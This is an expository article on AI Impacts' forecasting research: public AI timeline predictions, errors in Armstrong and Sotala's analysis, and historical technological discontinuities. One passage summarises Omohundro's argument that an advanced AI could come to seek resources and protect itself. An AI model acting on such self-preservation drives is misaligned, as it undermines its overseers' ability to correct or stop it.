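The two accounts are compatible because they mostly cover different periods. Christiano and Grace began the project in 2014 for reasons of their own, and from 2015 MIRI used the project for forecasting research that MIRI no longer wanted to run itself. The move was still incomplete in 2015, when MIRI published two historical case studies by Grace as its own technical reports. One was about the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, and the other was about the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to limit the danger of nuclear weapons.

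### AI Impacts in 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts is still based at MIRI, but it is much smaller than it was a few years ago. In October 2023 it listed four full-time staff: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger. It now lists all four among its 18 past contributors. Grace, the lead researcher, is the only person still listed under research, and two others have support roles.

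Its best-known continuing work is a survey of AI researchers, which Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. On 31 October 2025 she answered common criticisms of the survey's methods on the AI Impacts blog and wrote that the 2024 results were "coming soon". That was still the blog's newest post in April 2026. The previous post, a reanalysis of the 2023 survey by Ben Weinstein-Raun, appeared in December 2024.

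## Public predictions of AI, collected by MIRI and reworked by AI Impacts

Before AI Impacts ran its own survey, it worked on predictions that people had volunteered in books, articles and interviews. MIRI had paid Wang and Potter to collect them, and Sotala had sorted them into categories. In August 2012 Armstrong put the collection online in two versions, one with his own estimate of the date each person had in mind and one without. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he encouraged readers to use the second version to make their own estimates. Grace and Christiano later did so for AI Impacts, and came to doubt some of Armstrong and Sotala's conclusions.

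### What Armstrong and Sotala found

Very few of the 95 statements that gave some kind of timeline named a year by which the speaker thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each statement to a single year, which he called the median date. He used the 50% year if the speaker gave one, the midpoint if the speaker gave a range, and the median expert's answer for a poll of several experts. When someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. A phrase like "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end date, so he judged which was meant from the surrounding text. One of the 95 predictions was his own, from 2007, and put AI in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert's and said he no longer stood by it.

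Experts' predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years, which Armstrong and Sotala took as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. By their count, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing distinguished the experts from the non-experts, and that recent predictions might well contain the same errors as the failed ones.

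Psychological research had led Armstrong and Sotala to expect this. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task many times and soon learn whether they were right, as a weather forecaster does. Someone who predicts human-level AI gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also separated problems that need only "grind" from those that need insight. A manager can often estimate how long a known amount of work will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major open problem. Many forecasters assumed that AI would arrive once computers were fast enough, without showing that it required no new ideas.

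Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used the case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* to examine whether a careful reader could have picked out the good predictions at the time, and often the reader could not have. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference were the best experts available, and their plan was sensible and detailed. But they badly underestimated the difficulty of problems such as getting machines to use language, on which they expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, yet in 1965 he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and largely for the right reasons.

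Kurzweil's case was more mixed. Nine volunteers checked predictions he had made in 1999 for the year 2009, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive for such specific claims. But one of the reviews Kurzweil had commissioned of his own record scored him at 102 out of 108, so they advised readers to trust his model of steadily improving computers more than his personal judgement.

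The remaining two cases, which gave no dates, were the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer could behave exactly like a person who understands Chinese and still understand nothing, and Omohundro's paper on AI drives. Armstrong and colleagues accepted Omohundro's argument that an advanced AI *could* come to seek resources and protect itself, but thought that showing it very likely *would* required further assumptions. They recommended relying on explicit models over expert intuition and expressing more uncertainty in every kind of prediction. Five famous cases are weak support for general advice, since people remember the Dartmouth proposal partly because it turned out so wrong.

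### How AI Impacts edited and recoded the data

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which went online in May 2015, describes a version with 65 predictions instead of 95. Grace and Christiano removed duplicates, statements that did not seem to be about general AI, and predictions made within ten years of an earlier one by the same person. They also removed the summary results of large surveys, because a survey's median differs in kind from one person's public statement. They added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. The deleted entries are still on a separate sheet of the spreadsheet, most with an explanation.

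AI Impacts removed some entries because of how the collectors had found them. Its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a group of people who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The original collection included only the "within 70 years" answers as predictions, so it would have shown a wait of 70 years almost regardless of what the group as a whole believed. Kurzweil also bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection likewise recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

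These changes made little difference to the predicted dates overall. Under Armstrong's coding, the median prediction stayed at 2030, and the mean rose from 2040 to 2046. The mean is a poor summary because a few people named very distant years.

AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date with two. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is less likely than not. The table applies both methods to three statements, each supposedly made in 2010.

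| Statement | Armstrong's median date | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | His rules do not cover it | None | 2080 |
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will come within 100 years" | 2060 if a range, 2110 if an end date | 2110 | None |

The methods differ most on "within 100 years". AI Impacts pointed out that Armstrong's coding could place someone who said this 50 years away from someone who said "in about 100 years", although the two probably mean much the same. AI Impacts' own coding can also mislead. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, but may expect it within decades. The year in which a person thinks AI becomes more likely than not may therefore be earlier than the minPY or, for the same reason, later than the maxIY.

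The median maxIY was 2033 and the median minPY was 2037, both a few years later than Armstrong's median of 2030. Some statements give only one of the two dates, so the years from 2033 to 2037 are not a window in which a typical predictor expected AI.

AI Impacts did not retest Armstrong and Sotala's findings on the edited data because, it explained, most of them were matters of judgement, such as whether a graph showed "a visible difference" between experts and non-experts. Grace and Christiano might have judged even the original graph differently, so a new verdict would not have shown whether the change in the data mattered. This is a good reason not to repeat a comparison by eye, but a weaker one for not recounting how many predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead, which needs little judgement once each prediction has a date.

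Editing could not make the collection representative either. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced where the 65 predictions came from and found that about 70% belonged to three circles:

- Five were by the earliest AI scientists, from before 1971.
- Eighteen were by a close-knit group of futurists who had met in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists.
- Twenty-three came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a blogger interested in AI risk, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

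Many of the predictions came from sources connected to MIRI. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, which MIRI had created, and Yudkowsky was one of the futurists. Muehlhauser thought that people from another community, such as machine learning, might have found a fairly different set, and he warned against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in this one.

### Whether experts differ from other people

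Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. One of its eight columns on how people had arrived at their predictions was labelled "expert authority". The label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. It was applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

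Because of the error, some people appeared on both sides of the comparison. Kurzweil, for instance, counted as an expert when he gave no reasons and as a non-expert when he did. Grace found five such people, who accounted for a little over 10% of the data, and several others who seemed to be misclassified. The 2014 paper repeated the claim that experts and non-experts do not differ, so the error affects that paper too.

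Grace did not have time to classify everyone properly and redo the analysis. The nearest substitute was a 2015 division by AI Impacts, which separated artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers from other people in AI. AGI researchers try to build machines with the full range of human mental abilities. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) describes the sorting as quick, imprecise, and based mostly on what Christiano knew about the people. He did not think he had looked at their predicted dates first, but he probably knew some of them already.

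The first two columns of figures below cover predictions made since 2000. The last two also include earlier predictions, and come from a partial reanalysis that Armstrong contributed to Grace's post on the error.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median minPY since 2000 | AI in 10–25 years | AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
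| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions look quite different, contrary to what Armstrong and Sotala had reported. The median AGI researcher expected AI 18 years sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. The figures for futurists and others are based on six people each. Grace also suspected that Christiano may have been more likely to call someone a futurist if the person sounded confident about futuristic technology.

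Grace considered several explanations for the 18-year gap. People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, and AGI researchers may do this with AGI. They may also know more than their colleagues about how close it is. Researchers who think AGI is feasible are also more likely to work on it, so the field would be optimistic even if everyone in AI were equally well informed. Grace found it hard to believe that this last effect played no part. She could not tell from the data which explanations were right, because all of them would produce similar graphs.

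The choice between them affects how far to trust the earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on the bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. The paper concludes that predictions as a whole are probably too early "by roughly decades". But the bias could be smaller than these gaps, and the larger gap depends on the six "others".

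More recent experience gives some support to the explanation based on knowledge. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours raises a similar worry about selection among the leaders of AI companies, but judges that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if too optimistic. A broader panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) still gives later dates, with the median expert predicting AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. This is very close to the 2051 figure for AI researchers in MIRI's collection, although the two questions defined the predicted AI differently.

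### Whether AI is always twenty years away

The finding about 15 to 25 years did not depend on the misread column, because it held for the whole collection. Armstrong concluded from his reanalysis that every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. In the first report of the results, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), he had originally set out to test the popular idea that people always expect a new technology in 20 to 30 years. That range did not quite fit, so he proposed 15 to 25 years instead. A range chosen after looking at the data will usually fit them better than one chosen in advance. The data show that people who make public predictions often expect AI within a few decades, but they are weaker evidence that people favour any specific range of years.

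Armstrong and Sotala had also argued that recent predictions resembled failed ones and so were probably wrong in the same way. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this argument because of selection bias. Short-term predictions fail sooner, so they are overrepresented among the failures. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If there is no AI by the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: three of the ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but a third of all the predictions, even though people made the same mix of predictions each time.

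If people keep predicting in the same way, failed predictions should therefore show shorter waits for AI than the whole collection does. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two look alike, so later predictors must have been giving shorter waits than earlier ones. Armstrong and Sotala inferred the opposite, that recent predictions are like the old ones.

AI Impacts made a more direct comparison and found that predictions had changed little over time. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it gave until AI was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. AI Impacts also compared people who made predictions before 2000 with those who made them after. The shares of each group expecting AI within any given number of years never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance. But most of the predictions were made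 within twenty years of one another, so views had little time to change.

AI Impacts noted that it can be reasonable to predict the same wait year after year, although this may also look like evidence that people choose a date that is exciting but too distant for anyone to check soon. For example, someone who thinks that AI has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year will expect a median wait of about 34 years. If AI doesn't arrive this year, they will give the same answer next year.

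Another suspicion is that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, called this the Maes-Garreau law, partly after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes reportedly found that public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

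If the law held for AI, people would predict a wait about one year shorter for each extra year of age. In the edited collection, the correlation between age and predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017). Armstrong and Sotala had reached the same conclusion by another method. They could estimate how long the person would live for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) put AI within five years of the expected death.

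Together, the two results make a strong version of the law very unlikely for human-level AI. A mild tendency is still possible, because with at most 65 predictions a true correlation of about −0.25 could still produce a figure this close to zero. A few very distant dates can also distort a correlation. The law may still hold for mind copying, which could save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would.

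### Whether public predictions are earlier than private ones

Selection bias could make the collected public predictions too early overall. AI Impacts gave the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will describe it, and a collector will record their predictions. Those who expect it later may not mention it at all. Surveys should have less of this bias, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions and then answer whether or not their views are exciting.

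To measure the bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. It used Kruel's interviews, polls at an AGI conference in 2009 and at FHI's conference in 2011, and a reader poll by a blogger named Klein. It also used an informal poll at the AI@50 conference and Bainbridge's survey of 26 technologists. Where a survey mixed two groups, AI Impacts gave the two groups' medians as a range.

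| Survey | Median in similar public statements | Median in survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI conference, 2011 | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Klein's readers | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| AI@50 | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within range |
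| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates "on the order of a decade" later than public predictions do. It also gave the difference as 0 to 2 decades in one place and less than a decade in another. It called the comparison rough and made little attempt to adjust for other differences between the groups.

The four surveys with a single number in the last column differ from the statements by an average of almost ten years, but this figure depends heavily on the Bainbridge survey. The statements in the Bainbridge row have a median of 2062, which probably includes the three "others" from before 2000. The median for "others" since 2000 was 2101. AI Impacts used medians from 2000 onwards for the AI and AGI researchers. If it had done the same for Bainbridge, the survey's date would have been 16 years earlier than the statements' median, and the average difference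 would have been zero.

The rows without a number are little help. The range for the FHI conference is 29 years wide, so a bias of a decade could easily go unnoticed. The result for AI@50 is less exact than it looks, because AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* gives the median as later than 2056, and it may lie beyond the range.

Other flaws could hide a real bias. Kruel's interviews are in both sets of data, so the comparison partly compares people with themselves. He also approached his interviewees with questions, which makes them less like people who volunteer a prediction. Surveys often record the year by which a person thinks there is a 50% chance of AI, while the minPY of a public statement may be later than that year. There are good general reasons to expect public predictions to be somewhat early, but these seven comparisons cannot show by how much.

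### Whether early AI researchers were too optimistic

The edited collection's six predictions from before 1980 all gave a wait shorter than 30 years, the median for the collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%. This seems to support the common claim that AI researchers have always promised too much, but not necessarily the claim that often accompanies it, that today's forecasts deserve the same discount.

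That calculation treats the six predictions as independent, which they probably were not. Most were by early AI scientists who knew one another's views. In 1961, for example, Marvin Minsky said he believed that Herbert Simon and his colleagues shared his optimism. The probability is also too low if Grace and Christiano calculated it only after noticing the pattern.

In a 1972 survey, Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (2013), which Armstrong posted on Sotala's behalf, lists when 63 of them expected machines to reach adult human level. None chose five years, one chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty and 26 chose more than fifty. The median answer was fifty years, longer than in most surveys since.

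The original collection counted the 63 answers as one prediction under Armstrong's rule for polls, giving them together the same weight as a single author's guess. Grace (2015) found in *Michie and overoptimism* that the collection had only eleven other predictions from before 1980. A twelfth was apparently Michie's survey again, entered by accident under the names of two other researchers. Only six early statements remained after the editing, so the survey covered about ten times as many people. Grace argued that if the two sources disagreed, the people who made the public statements were the outliers.

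Armstrong and Sotala had already noticed part of this. In August 2012, a reader suggested that they separate people who volunteered a prediction from people who answered a survey. In a post about Michie the following February, they took his survey as a sign that mainstream experts were more pessimistic than those who volunteered predictions, and they repeated the point in a 2014 footnote. AI Impacts agreed with them about Michie's numbers but thought this conclusion went too far, because most of the public statements were from recent decades and the survey was from the early 1970s.

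The dates explain part of the conflict. Most of the six early statements came from the 1950s and 1960s, while Michie's respondents had seen 16 years of slow progress since the Dartmouth conference. Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that many experts then learned from its failure. The mathematician I. J. Good began to adjust even earlier. In 1962 he guessed that machines would outdo people by 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

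Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate some of the early hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

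Michie's results are a coarse guide to what computer scientists thought in 1972, but a better one than these quotations. The survey seems to have had no option between twenty and fifty years, so some people who chose fifty may have meant thirty-five. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so the 37 respondents (59%) who chose fifty years or less were too optimistic. The 20 who chose fifty may still prove to have been much closer than the 17 who expected it by 1992.

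## Historical cases of sudden jumps in technology

Grace and her colleagues used the history of other technologies to try to judge whether human-level AI will arrive gradually or all at once. Surveys and public predictions are little help with this question because they record when people expect human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is based on the idea that if ships, explosives and medicines have rarely jumped far ahead of their earlier progress, a sudden jump to human-level AI is also less likely, unless AI is unusual in some relevant way.

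Whether AI progress will be gradual or abrupt affects what people preparing for AI should watch. Grace (2015) pointed out in one of the blog's first posts that anyone who expects gradual progress can learn a lot from how much AI systems improve each year, or from how fast automation replaces workers. Someone who expects an abrupt change can learn much less from these indicators, since they might look normal until shortly before it. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, preparing for the possibility that one group gains a decisive lead is also more valuable if large jumps are common.

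### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation. A researcher picks a metric, works out how fast it had been improving, calculates how long that trend would have taken to produce the new improvement, and subtracts the time since the previous record.

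For a straight-line trend, the size of a discontinuity in years is the increase over the last record divided by the yearly rate of progress, minus the years since that record. Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the metric had been gaining two units a year. A new record of 800 units is 200 units higher, which is 100 years of progress at that rate. It came after five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

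Many technologies instead improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. If a metric grew at rate g a year and one event multiplied it by m, the step equals ln(m)/ln(1+g) years of past progress. The size of the discontinuity is that number minus the years since the previous record. At 2% a year, a tenfold step equals about 116 years of progress, so if the previous record was six years old, the discontinuity is about 110 years. A century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress in one step therefore doesn't count as a discontinuity.

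AI Impacts counted jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and called those of at least a hundred years large. A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. A departure is not very surprising if the earlier records are few or erratic.

The researchers chose the shape of each trend by eye, and the result can depend on that choice. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. Against an exponential trend, the ship was about 400 years ahead. But the warship sizes fit a hyperbola better, one that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

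### Nuclear weapons

Explosives are the most dramatic example. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses a measure called relative effectiveness, which is the weight of TNT that does the same work as a unit weight of the explosive. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 in the year 800. Hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive before the atomic bomb, scored 1.85 in 1942. This is a 3.7-fold improvement in 1,142 years, or about 0.115% a year.

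Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500, some 2,430 times the previous record. On an exponential trend, that jump equalled roughly 6,800 years of progress at the earlier rate (ln(2,430) / ln(1.00115), minus the three years since 1942), which AI Impacts rounds to seven thousand. On a straight-line trend, it equalled about 3.8 million years. Leaving out the early gunpowder figure lowers the exponential estimate, but it stays above three thousand years. The true jump was slightly larger, because Fat Man's weight includes the whole bomb, while the other weights are for the explosive alone.

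The available cost figures do not suggest that nuclear weapons were also a leap in explosive power per dollar. The bomb's pilot reportedly put its price at about $25 million. AI Impacts used this figure to estimate a cost of $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with a share of the bomb's development cost. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. This comparison probably understates the cost of conventional bombs, since it counts only their explosive filling, and there is no long series of prices from which to calculate a discontinuity. Cost per ton was also only part of nuclear weapons' military value, because a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

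Yudkowsky had used nuclear physics as an analogy for AI. Adding uranium to a pile has little effect until the pile reaches critical mass, and then the chain reaction runs away. An AI that improves itself might behave similarly. Grace (2015) objected in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this describes a single pile and has almost nothing to do with why weapons improved so suddenly. Chemical explosives also rely on chain reactions. The sudden improvement came from moving from chemical to nuclear energy, with no source of intermediate strength, and she saw "no obvious analog in AI" for that.

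Seven weeks later, Grace (2015) gave critical mass a larger role in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* She used jet-powered cars to show that a better source of energy does not guarantee a jump. The first ones to beat piston-engined cars were only a little faster, and then kept improving more quickly. She guessed that nuclear weapons had no such weak early versions because a small or badly contained charge would not explode. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that very weak nuclear weapons are possible, such as the American Davy Crockett, equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter answered that even the Davy Crockett was much closer to other nuclear weapons in power per weight. Neither commenter settled whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945, which Grace's explanation depends on.

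### Penicillin and syphilis

Penicillin was a very important discovery and seemed a good candidate for a sudden jump. Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, tested this idea using syphilis, which penicillin cures. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* later added more data.

American deaths from syphilis fell by 98%, but this took decades. The largest step in the trend equaled about five years of earlier progress and came around 1940, two years before the United States had made enough penicillin to treat ten patients. Reported cases also fell without a jump, but AI Impacts had only three years of figures from before penicillin was mass-produced, so it could say little about the earlier trend.

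Penicillin was also not clearly better at curing patients who finished their treatment. Reported cure rates were above 90% for the older treatment, arsenic and bismuth, and about 85% for early penicillin, though the two figures may not use the same definition of a cure. But the older treatment took about a year and was so toxic that perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it. Penicillin took around eight days, and nearly everyone finished.

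If both sets of figures are right, the share of all patients whom doctors cured rose nearly fourfold, from a little over 20% to about 85%. Whether this was a jump depends on how fast the share had been growing, which nobody has measured. Grace thought the rise might equal thirty years of progress or much more. The later study tentatively concluded that there was no large discontinuity, because the arsenic drug Salvarsan had been an enormous improvement as recently as 1910. Before that, the usual treatment was mercury, which killed many patients.

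### From a few cases to 38 trends

AI Impacts dates its nuclear weapons page to 31 December 2014, and Grace began covering the subject on the blog nine days later with two posts. Her second-best case at that point was high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than earlier superconductors. The page for the whole investigation followed on 2 February 2015, the same day as the penicillin post. The investigation was one of the two studies named in the Future of Life Institute's grant.

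AI Impacts also offered the public rewards for examples. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* explained that entrants had to send a paragraph with sources, ideally including a series of measurements over time. The researchers also gathered suggestions from Facebook, Quora and friends, and searched Google Images for steep graphs, which brought the total to about ninety candidates. They chose which ones to examine based on how likely a jump seemed and whether they could find data. According to AI Impacts, about fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

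In April 2020, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, announced that the investigation had grown to 37 trends. The main page counts 38, in 21 areas, and gives these results:

| | Steps of 10 years or more | Steps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| All discontinuities | 88 | 39 |
| Robust discontinuities | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one robust one | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

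One event can cause a jump in several related trends, so the 88 discontinuities came from only 63 events. Ten of these produced a step that was both large and robust:

| Event | Year | Metric | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
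| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | About 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

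A technology's fame did not reliably indicate whether it belonged in this table. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which Grace had used as an example of how to check a claim about progress, was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per person per day. But Grace did not judge this jump robust because the earlier figures are so doubtful, and American cotton production was already rising just as fast before Whitney's machine. Particle accelerators and telecommunications showed no discontinuities of ten years or more.

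### What the jumps had in common

Four of the ten events were faster ways of getting something across the Atlantic, and at least two of those followed a good deal of gradual progress that didn't show up in the record. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean, so it didn't count towards the record. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further over the next sixteen years. When their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so, they were four times as fast as the liners.

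The missile was a similar case. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must first accelerate to thousands of miles an hour to reach another continent. Grace thought that someone tracking the speed and range of rockets could have predicted this jump. That is encouraging for people who want warning of a jump in AI, provided they know which underlying trend to watch.

Other jumps had more to do with what people wanted to build. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The German army used the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. The gun carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Engineers may therefore have been able to build one much earlier but seen no reason to.

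Jumps also tended to be followed by faster growth. Grace noticed that the pace of progress had changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. She called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

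### Whether large jumps are rare

The argument from these cases to AI starts from the claim that large jumps are rare. AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it studied. It acknowledged that its researchers had gone looking for jumps, so it treated this figure as, at best, an upper bound for technology in general. This bias helps the argument, since an unselected set of trends should contain fewer jumps. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and could have missed some jumps.

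An independent survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. The one-third figure is a guess, but the result fits the view that 32% is too high.

How rare jumps are also depends on whether one counts by year or by amount of progress. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust discontinuity in any given year, but such jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress. The second figure is more relevant to AI, because people want to know whether a jump will carry the technology past a particular level of performance, human-level AI, whatever the year. The 14% figure is an overestimate for technology in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the "extremely low base rate" on which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress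 around the development of AGI* (2018) relies. That phrase dates from when the project had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. By 2020 Grace had concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she used to think, "though still not that common".

Even a sound base rate can mislead in a particular case. *Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* imagines a debate between a Gradualist and a Catastrophist who do not know that nuclear weapons are possible. They can see that the Sun is far more powerful than any explosive, but they have no theory of what powers it. People today can similarly see that human brains are far more capable than most software. A thousand years of slow improvement in explosives would have supported the Gradualist, who would have been wrong. The parable is a fair warning against certainty, but the base rate is still useful, because someone who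 predicted a jump in every technology would have been wrong much more often.

### Whether the choice of metric decides the answer

Almost any technology will show a jump on some metric. AI Impacts tried to exclude contrived metrics, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to Grace's street from one shop. Even among sensible metrics, the choice affected the result. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

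To see which metrics were most prone to jumps, AI Impacts sorted them by how closely they tracked what people wanted. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six trends in how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3, none of them large. This is evidence for gradual progress in the abilities that AI developers are trying to improve, though six trends is a small sample.

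The pattern has a possible economic explanation. AI Impacts imagined that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would barely jump. The figures for nuclear weapons are at least consistent with this. But the argument depends on manufacturers seeing the threshold coming and having time to spend the money, so it works less well for a discovery that surprises its own developers.

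A related worry is that by the time a machine has every skill it needs to replace a person at a job, it may be far better than people at most of them. A self-driving car that is safe enough for public roads might be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that people usually start using a machine's skills one at a time. Drivers already let computers navigate, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation. It conceded that some skills, such as a computer's quick reactions, cannot be used separately.

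### Whether AI is a special case

Past technologies are a good guide to AI only if AI resembles them, and there are several arguments that it does not. The most widely discussed is the intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. It wanted either a specific reason to think this loop would be exceptional or a quantitative model showing very fast growth, but knew of neither.

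The reply places the burden of proof reasonably, but the historical cases add little to it. None of the 38 trends measures a technology that could take over the research on itself. The method is also poorly suited to detecting an intelligence explosion, in which each step would be only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts' researchers generally started a new, steeper trend after two fast steps in a row, so an intelligence explosion could look smooth by this method. Growth in the land speed record, for example, rose from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year around the time of the first jet-powered cars, but the record had no discontinuity of even ten years when measured against progress across all records.

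AI Impacts found the other arguments weak too. Some people think intelligence rests on one simple idea, so finding it would bring most of the progress at once. But people have invented many simple things, and discontinuities are still rare. Others point out that a developer could copy a finished AI onto many computers within days. This is true of all software, and a new program normally replaces one only slightly worse, so copying can amplify a jump but is unlikely to create one.

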